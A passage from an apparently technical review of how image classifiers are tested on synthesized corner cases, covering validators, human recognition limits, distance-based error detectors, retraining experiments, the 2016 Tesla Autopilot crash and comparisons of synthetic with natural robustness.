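| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accept every image | About 96% | About 81% | – |

DeepNaqqal's reported gain of up to 14% over the best rival is its lead over SelfOracle on MNIST. Its lead over the best rival is 6.7 points on SVHN and 1.4 on ImageNet. On digits, all six rivals do worse than a rule that accepts every image, while DeepNaqqal beats that rule by about 2 points on MNIST and 5 on SVHN. The MNIST test set has roughly 143 images, about six of them invalid, so DeepNaqqal's advantage over the rule there is about three images.

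Maryam and colleagues also tested DeepNaqqal on each generator after training it only on the others. It averaged 96.0% on MNIST, 81.9% on SVHN and 92.9% on ImageNet, where DAIV was slightly better at 93.9%. They conclude that it transfers well to unseen generators, but the MNIST average is high mainly because four of the five generators produced almost no invalid digits. On DeepXplore, which produced 18 of the 19 invalid digits, it scored 84.3%, while accepting every image as valid would have scored 81%. When the training set included DeepXplore images, it scored 98.0% on other DeepXplore images. The difference is unsurprising, since the training set without DeepXplore had only one invalid digit.

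On SVHN, DeepNaqqal's average across unseen generators was only one point higher than that of a rule that accepts every image. DeepNaqqal did better than the rule on DeepJanus (73.7% against 61%) but worse on SINVAD (82.6% against about 91%), where it rejected images that people had accepted.

The prompts included no training examples, because in early trials the language models just repeated the labels of any they were shown. People had agreed that all of DLFuzz's noisy MNIST digits were valid, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of them. Newer models may do better, but the results do not support using a language model of that generation as the only judge.

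None of these validators checks the label. A program that only classifies images as valid or invalid should accept an upside-down 6, because it looks like a 9. DAIV and SelfOracle accepted every SINVAD image for SVHN. People judged 90% of the images they agreed on to be valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. A tester who uses a validator therefore still needs a person to check the labels.

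### How far an image can change before people fail

Testers can avoid many images that no longer match their label by choosing a parameter range within which people still recognise the object. Merlo and colleagues chose their range by looking at samples themselves. This is quick, but a tester who has just seen the upright picture already knows what the tilted one shows.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured the limits of human recognition with about 2,000 people. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a pattern of noise, and said whether the photograph had shown a car. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The experiment covered eight changes, including blur, brightness, contrast, noise and an overlay of frost. For each change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered photographs.

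Hu and colleagues did not set limits on the parameters themselves, because the same setting can affect two photographs differently. Brightening helps in a dark photograph and hides detail in a pale one. They used a measure of visual change,

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

where VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 meaning all of it. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the picture, count as 0. Hu and colleagues then found the limit in three steps:

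1. They sorted the altered photographs by Δᵥ and divided them into groups.
2. They calculated how often people were right in each group and smoothed the results into a curve.
3. They set the limit at the first group in which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

For frost on ImageNet photographs, the limit was 0.84. A second limit, based on whether people gave the same answer as they did for the original image, even if that answer was wrong, was 0.91. On CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, both limits were 0.61, so a tester can't apply one dataset's limit to another.

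The limits also depend on the experiment. People who see an image for longer than a fifth of a second can probably recognize it through more frost. A small drop in accuracy is harder to detect with fewer participants, so a smaller experiment would tend to give a wider range.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers within the human limits, and none met the requirement with 95% confidence. On ImageNet the shortfalls were tiny. Under frost, for example, ResNet-50 was right on 99.07% of pictures instead of 99.57%. On CIFAR-10, one network lost 8 points when the contrast changed. The networks had to tell cars from everything else, which is an easy task, so these results are weak evidence of how they would do with a thousand classes.

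The experiment did not include rotation, shear or scaling, and the measure of visual change does not suit them, because it assumes that the change weakens the picture or adds noise locally without moving anything. For rotation, a tester could plot people's answers against the angle instead. Suppose people who have not seen the originals give these answers for a set of 7s:

| Rotation | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
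|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "7" | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% | 55% | 30% |

If the tester requires 95%, the range ends at 45 degrees, so a classifier error at 40 degrees is a candidate corner case but one at 70 degrees is not. The curve for 0s would hardly fall, while the curve for 6s would fall sharply near 180 degrees as people started labelling them "9". Each class therefore needs its own range, or the tester has to use the narrowest range for all of them.

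People still need to check the failures within such a range. Suppose a tester rotates 1,000 images of the digit 7 by 45 degrees, and people cannot read 50 of them. If the classifier gets 100 wrong, including those 50, half of its failures are not corner cases, even though people can read 95% of all the images. A search for failures tends to collect the hardest images, so the share people can read tends to be lower among the failures than across the whole range. Having two people check each failure would take 200 judgements here, compared with 2,000 for the whole set.

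### Do validators discard the corner cases?

Validators such as DAIV reject images that are unlike the training data, as synthesized corner cases have to be. This is a serious objection to filtering with them, because a perfect validator of this kind would discard every corner case and keep only ordinary errors. DeepTest's filter has a similar effect, since it discards the settings at which a network does badly on average.

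Whether this is a fault depends on what "valid" means. Zhang and colleagues count an image as invalid if it lies outside the distribution the network learned, because they think a network shouldn't be expected to handle such images. This is reasonable for a scanner that always receives upright forms, but for a phone app that reads digits at any angle, it would rule out images that users will send. Riccio and Tonella avoid this problem by counting an image as valid whenever people can recognise the object in it.

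Real validators are far from perfect, so they don't discard every case. Merlo and colleagues rotated pictures of clothes until a network misclassified them, then measured how typical the network's activations were of the class it had wrongly chosen. In seven of the ten classes, many rotated pictures produced activations as typical as those from ordinary pictures, while random noise mostly did not. A validator based on this measure would accept many of the misclassified pictures and reject those least like the training data.

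A validator trained on human answers isn't designed to reject images for being unfamiliar, which is the best argument for DeepNaqqal's approach. But its test images came from the same five generators, none of which rotates or shears, so the results don't show whether it would accept a 7 turned by 40 degrees. Until somebody tests that, it is safer to use a validator's score to prioritize failures for human review than to delete the ones it rejects.

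## Is absence from the training data the cause?

A synthesized corner case must be both misclassified and unlike the training data, but meeting both conditions does not prove that the unlikeness causes the error. If it does, misclassified images should lie farther from the training images in the network's internal representation than correctly classified images do, and the errors should stop once the developer adds the missing kind of image to the training set.

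### Measuring distance with activations

Pixel distance is of little use for the first test, because a small shift can change every pixel of a striped picture. Surprise adequacy, a measure that software-testing researchers proposed in 2019, compares activations instead. Its distance-based version is

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

Here α(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in a chosen layer, xₐ is the training image closest to x within x's class, and x_b is the training image closest to xₐ in any other class. The ratio is large when x is far from its own class compared with the gap between that class and its neighbours.

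Ouyang and colleagues used this ratio and three variants of it to find misclassified digits. The first variant measures the distance in the denominator from x instead of from xₐ. The second replaces the nearest training images with the centres of their classes. The third uses the centre of a small neighbourhood, such as the 20 nearest images, so that a single odd training image close to x cannot make x look ordinary.

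The first modification changes what the ratio measures. Suppose a layer has two units, the nearest training 2 has the activations (4, 3), and the nearest training 7 has (4, 7). A network reads three new images as 2s:

| New image | Activations | Original ratio | Ratio measured from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 2 | (4, 2) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| An image halfway between the classes | (4, 5) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
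| An image far from both | (8, 0) | 1.25 | 0.62 |

The original ratio is highest for the image least like the training data, and the modified ratio is highest for the image on the border between two classes.

Ouyang and colleagues report their results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified digit scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the MNIST test set, the original ratio reached 0.942 in the first convolutional layer and 0.976 in the last layer. Measuring from x raised these figures to 0.966 and 0.983, and the neighbourhood version raised them to 0.981 and 0.997.

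High AUC values can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. The network made 83 errors on 10,000 digits. At an AUC of 0.976, about 239 correctly classified digits score higher than the average misclassified one, and at 0.997 about 34 still do.

The results also depend on which class the formula uses for x. A detector in use has access only to the class the network predicted, but Ouyang and colleagues do not specify whether they used that or the true class. A misclassified digit usually ends up close to the predicted class, so measuring from the true class would give it a high score almost automatically.

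These results only partly support the first prediction. The digits were ordinary test images, so a high score means an unusual image from a familiar distribution. The ratio also detected errors better once it measured closeness to a border, which suggests that many of these digits were misclassified because they resembled two classes rather than because they were unlike anything in the training set.

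Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on digits with adversarial perturbations. The original ratio separated the misclassified digits from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the attack, and the neighbourhood version achieved 0.92 to 0.99. The perturbed digits still looked much like the originals, so an image can look similar to the training data to a person but be far from it in the network's internal representation. The study did not test rotated, sheared or brightened digits.

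### When the layers disagree with the answer

A second kind of detector asks which class an image resembles at each layer. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, built one called SelfChecker. For each class and layer, it estimates how densely the training images fill the space around a point x:

f̂(x) = (1 / mh) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Each of the m training images xᵢ adds a bell-shaped bump K to the density, and h sets the bumps' width. A layer's prediction is the class with the highest density at the new image's activations. If the predictions of at least half of the selected layers differ from the network's final prediction, SelfChecker raises an alarm, unless a second check cancels it.

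In one example, a network labels a 6 as a 1. The prediction from the first layer is also 1, but the predictions from the next two layers are 6. The image resembles the training 6s in those two layers, and the network still misclassifies it, so this kind of error is hard to attribute to a lack of similar images in the training data.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. When SelfChecker raises an alarm, it also suggests a replacement label. Using these suggestions raised accuracy by only about 0.14 percentage points on datasets with ten classes, and lowered it by about 0.65 points on a dataset with 100 classes. Comparing the layers' predictions is evidently more useful for detecting a wrong answer than for finding the right one.

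Across ten combinations of network and dataset, SelfChecker flagged 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of correct ones. How many errors it catches depends a good deal on which layers it uses. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, a simplified version caught 51% of one network's errors with selected layers and 33% with all of them. An image can therefore be far from the training data in one layer but not in another.

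Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tried to reproduce such results in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024). They reproduced the result for the only network in SelfChecker's published files, which was trained on CIFAR-10. SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of the network's 1,955 errors (64%) and raised false alarms on 239 of its 8,045 correct answers (3%). But SelfChecker crashed on tabular data, such as bank records, until the researchers changed how it estimated densities.

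DeepInfer, which derives conditions on the input from a network's weights, did less well. Its results matched the published ones for only two of its four datasets. Some of its scripts loaded precomputed values, and one was missing a branch of code. It also needed changes to run on images.

Pinconschi and colleagues modified SelfChecker and DeepInfer, compared them on CIFAR-10, and found them about equally effective. The comparison is doubtful because the counts for DeepInfer add up to 4,401 wrong answers, more than twice as many as the network made. The study did not cover surprise adequacy or transformed images, so it confirms that SelfChecker can find errors on ordinary pictures but does not show whether it can find them on tilted ones.

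### Distances for transformed images

In 2022, Xiao, Lin and colleagues, in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, tested a detector on rotated, sheared, enlarged, blurred, brightened and low-contrast images. Their tool, InputReflector, trains an extra network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. It then finds the distance d from a new image's embedding to the closest training image and compares it with two cut-offs:

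- If d is below K_in, the image is ordinary and the classifier's answer stands.
- If d is between K_in and K_out, the image is "deviating", meaning altered but still recognisable.
- If d is above K_out, the image is out-of-distribution and the tool raises an alarm for a person to deal with.

For a deviating image, the tool replaces the classifier's label with that of the nearest training image. It finds this image using a second embedding that places images of the same class close together. In the main experiments, blurred images were the only transformed images used for training, so the other five transformations tested whether the distances work for changes the tool was not trained on.

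The researchers made the deviating images by increasing each transformation until the classifier began to fail. They report checking by hand that every image was still recognisable. Applying six transformations to three test sets of 10,000 images each would produce at least 180,000 images to check. They also allowed rotations through a full circle, so they may have missed some upside-down 6s, which look like 9s.

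InputReflector recognised an average of 75.53% of the deviating images, but results varied widely between transformations. Across three networks, the AUC for telling failing images from ordinary ones was above 0.99 for blurred MNIST digits, between 0.70 and 0.97 for rotated digits, and between 0.55 and 0.72 for rotated CIFAR-10 pictures. On the network with the lowest AUC, the rotated CIFAR-10 pictures that failed were hardly farther from the training data than untouched ones.

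This could be evidence against the idea that absence causes the failures, or the measure may be flawed. A network that learned distances from blurred pictures would not necessarily place a tilted frog far from an upright one. SelfChecker, which relies on the classifier's own layers, did worse on the same images, with average AUC values between 0.53 and 0.65. Its designers assumed that images in use would resemble the training data.

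Errors also occurred on images that the detector placed close to the training data. Xiao and colleagues applied InputReflector to images from four test generators. The classifiers got nearly all of these images wrong. The average AUC was 0.79 for the generator whose images were easiest to detect, but 0.60 for DeepXplore and 0.52 for DLFuzz, which adds faint noise. By this measure, DLFuzz's failing images were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

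The experiment also compared untouched images only with transformed images that the network misclassified. If correctly classified tilted digits are just as far from the training data as misclassified ones, distance does not explain why only some of them fail. The same weakness can make Deep Validation's detector look better than it is.

### Adding the missing images

Retraining is the more direct test because it changes the supposed cause, the images' absence from the training data. Gao and Han tried it with three versions of LeNet trained on German road signs, which scored 88.6%, 90.7% and 91.8% on the ordinary test set. They then covered parts of 1,000 test images with rectangles or dots until the networks disagreed. The networks scored 23.8%, 58.6% and 57.1% on the resulting set, which also included some original images that already caused disagreement.

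Gao and Han added these images to the training set, retrained the networks and tested them again. Accuracy rose to 85.5%, 90.0% and 90.4%. They describe no separate set of covered signs for the second test, so the networks were apparently tested on images they had just trained on. The rise shows that the networks could learn those particular pictures, but not that they would recognise a new sign with a sticker on it.

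The two control experiments are more informative. In one, Gao and Han added the same number of unchanged test images, and in the other, training images that a standard program had randomly transformed. Neither helped much with the covered signs, which fits the idea that a network needs examples of the particular change it fails on.

Both controls did reduce failures under affine transformations, but by less than the targeted images did, and Gao and Han give no figures. A reduction is expected for the randomly transformed images but harder to explain for the unchanged ones, which contained no new rotations or shifts. The unchanged images and the seeds both came from the test set, so the network may have learned the upright sign and then recognised a slightly tilted copy. Retraining may also have moved the points at which the network fails.

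Engstrom and colleagues avoided this difficulty by searching for the worst rotation and shift again on each retrained network. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images prevented most of the failures on MNIST, which is the strongest evidence that missing examples cause them. The same kind of training hardly helped on ImageNet.

Both studies made their additional images with fixed rules. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead trains classifiers with learned models of natural variation, and tests whether a model learned on one dataset can be reused on another. Learning the change from pictures could help with lighting, because a shadow across a road sign does not add the same amount to every pixel. But it requires pictures that show the change, which the developer may not have.

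### Whether the repair carries over

If a network fails on tilted digits because it has never seen any, training it on blurred digits should not help. We can check this against the InputReflector experiments, in which Xiao and colleagues also retrained the classifiers themselves, first with added blurred images and then with both blurred and enlarged ones. The figures below are averages over their three networks.

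| Transformation in the test | MNIST, original | MNIST, blur added | MNIST, blur and zoom added | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, blur added | CIFAR-10, blur and zoom added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 45.5% | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| Zoom | 55.1% | 86.2% | 95.7% | 45.4% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| Brightness | 53.5% | 93.8% | 89.3% | 44.0% | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| Contrast | 53.9% | 93.7% | 89.7% | 44.0% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
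| Rotation | 53.5% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 44.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Shear | 51.5% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 43.7% | 61.8% | 62.2% |

Accuracy on the MNIST rotation test rose by 26 points after training on blurred images, even though the training set contained no rotated digits. But the way the researchers chose the test images can produce most of this gain.

Each failing image has the smallest change that made the original network misclassify it. Suppose that network starts to misread a certain 7 when it is rotated 22 degrees. A second network, trained on the same upright digits from different random weights, might start to misread it at 18 degrees or at 27. If the two are equally robust overall, the second will tolerate more rotation on about half of the digits, so it will get about half of the first network's failures right even though it is no better at reading tilted digits.

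The MNIST rotation result is not far above that level. The test sets appear to be half ordinary and half failing images, since a network that classified 99.0% of ordinary digits correctly scored 49.5% on one of the mixtures. If the retrained networks also classified 99% of the ordinary digits correctly, their 79.8% score on the rotation set means they classified about 61% of the failing digits correctly. For shear the figure is 64%. Both are small improvements on the 50% that chance alone might give.

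The same calculation gives about 88% for brightness and contrast, so training on blur does seem to help with them on MNIST. Blurring surrounds the strokes with grey and weakens their contrast, which may be similar enough to a change in lighting to explain the benefit. For zoom, the calculation gives about 73%, perhaps because enlarging a small picture also blurs it.

The second round of retraining supports the same conclusion. Adding enlarged digits raised the figure for zoom to about 92%, but left rotation at 59% and lowered the figures for brightness and contrast to about 80%. This fits Sehwag and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of change helps mainly with similar kinds.

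Xiao and colleagues report that InputReflector became 2.48% more accurate when they trained it on zoom as well as blur, but the averages in their tables rise by only about half a point, from 80.1% to 80.6%. On the four transformations still missing from its training, its accuracy fell slightly, from 76.8% to 76.0%.

The choice of test images also affects InputReflector's main result, a gain of 30.78 percentage points over the original classifiers, from 49.3% to 80.1%. Retraining the classifiers with blurred images did almost as well, at 79.7%. When Xiao and colleagues also added adversarial images to the training set, the retrained classifiers' average fell to 74.1%. In an earlier experiment, the part of the tool that looks up the nearest training image had been trained on none of the six transformations, yet it improved accuracy on the failing images by 47.34% (apparently percentage points).

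An improvement this large without any transformed images has two possible explanations. Either the failures were so marginal that almost any other network would have avoided many of them, or training with a different goal made better use of the same upright pictures. In both cases, the network could get the right answer without the missing images. Retraining a third network on the original data alone would have shown how much of the gain came from chance.

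### Very large training sets

Collections of many millions of photographs contain tilted, dark and badly framed pictures. If absence from the training data were the only cause, models trained on such collections should have far fewer corner cases of these kinds.

The evidence from large models is indirect. DINOv2 was more stable than ResNet-50 in Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel shift test, but they differ in architecture, size and training method as well as in the amount of training data, so the comparison cannot show that the extra data made DINOv2 more stable. Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison of large models did not cover rotation or shear.

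Absence from the training data is unlikely to explain the errors that remain under one-pixel shifts. Objects appear at many different positions in ordinary photographs, so a picture moved by one pixel is as typical of the training data as the original. Aliasing inside the network is a better explanation.

Large rotations are different because people normally photograph and publish pictures the right way up, so even a huge collection may contain few buses at 40 degrees. The size of a collection is therefore weak evidence of whether it covers a given object at a given angle. A developer who has the collection can search it, but an outside tester who finds that a commercial model misclassifies a tilted bus often cannot tell whether the training data included tilted buses.

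### Data or architecture

The rival explanation is that the architecture causes the errors. On this view, missing images matter only because a standard network needs examples of tilted 7s to recognise one.

Distances inside the network cannot be used to decide between the two, because they depend partly on the architecture. If a network's final activations stayed exactly the same when a picture was turned, a tilted 7 would lie exactly where its upright seed does, even if every 7 in the training set were upright. In a standard network trained on the same data, the tilted 7 may lie far from all the training 7s.

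Retraining can separate the explanations if the tester changes one thing at a time. Engstrom and colleagues kept the architecture and added rotated digits to the training data, which stopped most of the MNIST failures. Michaeli and Soudry redesigned the transformer but kept the same training photographs, and most of the label changes under shifts stopped. Because changing either the data or the architecture can work, success with one does not rule out the other as a cause.

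How much the training data matters also varies with the transformation. For one-pixel shifts, the evidence points to the architecture. For covered road signs, Gao and Han's controls point to the data, since adding other pictures hardly helped. Both explanations have support for large rotations. The disappointing ImageNet result suggests that including rotated pictures in the training set may not be enough if the network sees too few of the difficult angles. Worst-of-10 training, which concentrates on those angles, did much better on the same photographs.

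A cleaner experiment on rotation would train a standard network and one designed to handle rotation, each with and without rotated images. It would repeat each of the four combinations several times from different random weights, and choose the test angles without using any of the networks. If the network designed for rotation classifies tilted 7s well after training only on upright ones, the absence of tilted examples causes failures only in networks without that design. If it also fails until it is trained on tilted examples, there is much stronger evidence that their absence is the cause.

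## Comparison with failures on real photographs

Developers test classifiers on transformed images mainly to predict how well the classifiers will perform in use. This works only if networks that fail on transformed images also tend to fail on the images they receive in use. Researchers often cite road accidents to show that such failures matter, but the best-known accident does not closely resemble a failure on a transformed photograph.

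### The white trailer in Florida

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and adjusts its speed, was on. In a statement in Traffic Technology Today, Tesla said that both Autopilot and the driver missed the trailer's white side against a "brightly lit sky". News outlets repeated this explanation, including DW in *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), and Pei and colleagues used it to motivate DeepXplore. If the explanation is right, the crash resembles a synthesized brightness case, except that the driver missed the object too.

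The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), did not confirm Tesla's account. It places the sun high in the sky behind the car and cites a witness who said that glare was not a problem. The trailer may still have had low contrast with the sky. The car was heading east and the truck south, so the afternoon sun would have shone on the side of the trailer that faced the camera. Investigators recovered some of the camera's images, but none showed the crash, so nobody can darken the sky in an image of the trailer and check whether the system would then detect it.

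The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looked for defects in the car and described limits unrelated to light. NHTSA (2017) reports that the camera's chip relied on a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, and that the side of a trailer would not have been a "true" target in that set. The radar was suited to vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the car braked automatically only if camera and radar agreed. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla's system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and did not do so.

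These findings fit only part of the working definition of a corner case. The view of the trailer was unlike the training data, and according to NHTSA the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. But the car's records show that the system did not detect the truck; they do not show whether a classifier mislabeled it. A missing viewpoint is also a different fault from sensitivity to brightness, so a tester who brightened photographs of the rear ends of trucks would not have found it.

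NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019. A Tesla Model 3 struck a crossing semitrailer, and the NTSB found that Autopilot was engaged. The sun had not yet risen, so a brightly lit sky is unlikely to explain this crash. The crash involved a different model of car and happened three years later, so it does not establish what happened in Williston.

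Accidents show how dangerous a missed object can be, but they can rarely be traced to a single cause. The NTSB attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The Google car's collision with a bus, which Pei and colleagues also cite, did not involve an image classification error.

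### Turning the object instead of the picture

Rotating a photograph only rearranges what the camera recorded, so a picture of the front of a bus cannot be rotated to show its roof. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues instead rotated three-dimensional computer models of objects. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best, 20 of vehicles and 10 of street items such as traffic lights. They then produced the test images with a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a model, a light source and a camera.

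Six numbers describe an object's pose, three for its position and three for its rotation. For an object that faces the camera, yaw turns it left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll turns it clockwise or anticlockwise. Only roll resembles rotating a flat image, but rotating a photograph also turns the shadows, while rolling the object leaves the light where it is.

Alcorn and colleagues first rendered each object upright from 36 common viewpoints. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled 83.23% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then drew poses at random, with rotations through the full circle, and the median share of correct answers across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%. The 3D models, renderer and network were the same, so the changes in pose and distance must account for most of the drop. They also tested three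 lighting levels. For the typical object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and the worst level, too little to explain the 80-point fall.

The remaining 97% is not a rate of corner cases, because random rotation shows a bus on its roof as often as on its wheels, and few drivers see an overturned bus. Some errors may also involve objects too small to recognise, since correct answers were concentrated among objects near the camera. Alcorn and colleagues report that people can recognise many of the misclassified objects, but they did not measure how many. They also consider it ill-posed to assign a class to an object in an arbitrary pose.

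Small turns could cause an error. Starting from poses that the network labeled correctly, Alcorn and colleagues changed one pose parameter at a time and recorded the smallest change that led to a wrong label. The median was 8.02 degrees for pitch, 9.17 for roll and 10.31 for yaw, and a sideways shift of 2 pixels could also cause an error. However, the starting poses were random, and the network rarely labeled random poses correctly, so many of them were probably close to failing already. An ordinary upright view might tolerate larger turns.

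Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These rates are weak evidence that errors transfer between classifiers, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses in another of their experiments. The wrong labels are stronger evidence, since ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, far more than chance would produce with a thousand classes. YOLOv3, which locates objects as well as naming them and was trained on different photographs, misclassified 75.5% of the poses.

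Training AlexNet on rendered poses helped it recognize the objects in the training set but helped little with others, such as a different bus or taxi. After Alcorn and colleagues added rendered poses of 30 objects to its training data, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects, its error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

A renderer lets the tester change one property at a time, but a classifier that fails on a render might not fail on a photograph of the same pose. To check how realistic their renders were, Alcorn and colleagues made 116 pairs, each with a real photograph and a render in a closely matching pose, and judged that most of the renders looked real on their own. They also found photographs on the internet that the network misclassified because of unusual poses, and reproduced those poses with their 3D models. This confirms that such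 failures occur on real photographs, but it does not show what share of the failures on renders would also occur on photographs.

### Images from an overheated camera

A tester can also learn a transformation from examples instead of writing a formula for it. Yu and Li (2018), in *Intelligent corner synthesis via cycle-consistent generative adversarial networks*, learned a transformation that imitates the effect of high temperature on a camera's images. They wanted to estimate how often a stop-sign detector fails on images from a hot camera, despite having few such images to test it on.

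Their method uses two generators. One, g_F, turns an ordinary picture x into a high-temperature one, and the other, g_B, turns it back. Two further networks try to tell the generated pictures from the genuine ones, which pushes the generators to produce better imitations. The training also requires that

g_B(g_F(x)) ≈ x

so that a picture survives the round trip. Without this condition, the first generator could produce the same convincing picture whatever the input. The method does not need photographs of the same scene at both temperatures.

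Yu and Li tested a three-stage detector in which each stage rejects some of the images that contain no stop sign. The table shows the false positive rate, the share of such images that a stage wrongly lets through.

| Test images | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164,000 high-temperature | 14.67% | 6.42% | 5.85% | 0.0551% |
| 2,000 high-temperature | 5.60% | 8.57% | 0% | 0% |
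| 2,000 high-temperature and 162,000 synthesized | 14.76% | 5.27% | 4.78% | 0.0372% |

The paper's headline result, a reduction in validation error by up to 100 times, is for the first stage, where the small set was off by 9.07 percentage points and the mixed set by 0.09. The mixed set's error was 1.86 times smaller than the small set's in the second stage and about three times smaller for the complete detector. The mixed set still underestimated the overall false positive rate by about a third, but this is much more useful than an estimate of zero.

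The first-stage gain also depends on how poor the small set was, because a better-chosen set would have left less room for improvement. If the set contained about 2,000 independently drawn images without stop signs, the sampling error would be about 0.8 percentage points, so a miss of 9 points suggests that the set was unrepresentative.

Yu and Li based the high-temperature reference images on a physical model of the effect and public collections of traffic signs, not on photographs from a hot camera, so the comparison is also less direct than it appears. The experiment shows that a learned generator can imitate a simulation, but not that the simulation is accurate. The detector found 93.64% of the stop signs in all three test sets, so the gain concerned only false alarms. A sign that the detector misses would be a more natural example of a synthesized corner case.

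### Collections of difficult photographs

Unmodified photographs avoid doubts about realism, and two collections of them from 2019, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, became standard tests for ImageNet classifiers. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists it as a test of changes in viewpoint and background. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

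This selection means that ResNet-50's failure rate on ImageNet-A is 100% by design, so it doesn't measure how often the network fails in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet barely beat chance on ImageNet-A, while the scores of more accurate classifiers rose steeply with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Another network of the same quality as ResNet-50 would therefore have got most of these pictures wrong too, whereas many of the rotated digits in the InputReflector experiments may have been close calls that a comparable network would have got right.

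ObjectNet's compilers did not select pictures by whether a particular network failed on them, so its failure rates are easier to compare between networks. Those rates still reflect ObjectNet's mix of scenes and objects, which may not match what a phone app or a car encounters. Taori and colleagues note that some of its labels have been criticized as doubtful, but a substantial drop in accuracy remained after another researcher accounted for this.

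Neither collection shows what caused an individual error. A misclassified chair may be lying on its side in a dim, cluttered room, and without a matching picture of the same chair upright, nobody can tell whether the pose, the lighting or the clutter caused the error.

### Does synthetic robustness predict natural robustness?

Taori and colleagues studied this question by testing 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The synthetic tests covered 38 corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, plus changes of artistic style and adversarial perturbations. The natural tests used seven sets of unmodified images, including a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, neighbouring video frames, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

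A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because a better classifier tends to do better on every test. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on ordinary images, 40%, 50% and 60% on blurred ones, and 45%, 55% and 65% on difficult photographs. The blurred scores predict the photograph scores perfectly, but so do the ordinary scores, and the blur test has added nothing. Taori and colleagues therefore measured "effective robustness":

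ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and β gives the accuracy on changed images expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. If standard models that score 80% on ordinary images usually score 68% on ObjectNet, a model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 71% on ObjectNet has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

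By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Ordinary accuracy explained 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy among standard models. Most techniques for making networks robust did not improve results on the natural tests beyond what the networks' ordinary accuracy would predict.

Video frames were a partial exception. Two video tests scored networks on the worst frame in a short sequence, and networks trained on adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one and 4.9 on the other. But this training also made networks less accurate overall, so their accuracy on the worst frames was still lower than that of the same ResNet-50 without it, by an average of 8.5 points on the first test and 0.7 on the second.

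Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, but it did not always work. A ResNet152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on the dataset tests, while a ResNet101 trained on 300 million images lost 0.23 points.

These results are weaker evidence about rotation and shear because none of the three synthetic groups was devoted to them. A test with tilted photographs might predict failures on tilted objects better than a noise test. Even so, a good score on synthetic images is not by itself a reason to expect fewer failures in use.

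### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on driving scenes reached a more favourable conclusion, though with a less demanding test. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, all trained on a set of street photographs called Cityscapes. They compared the networks' scores on 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

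| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
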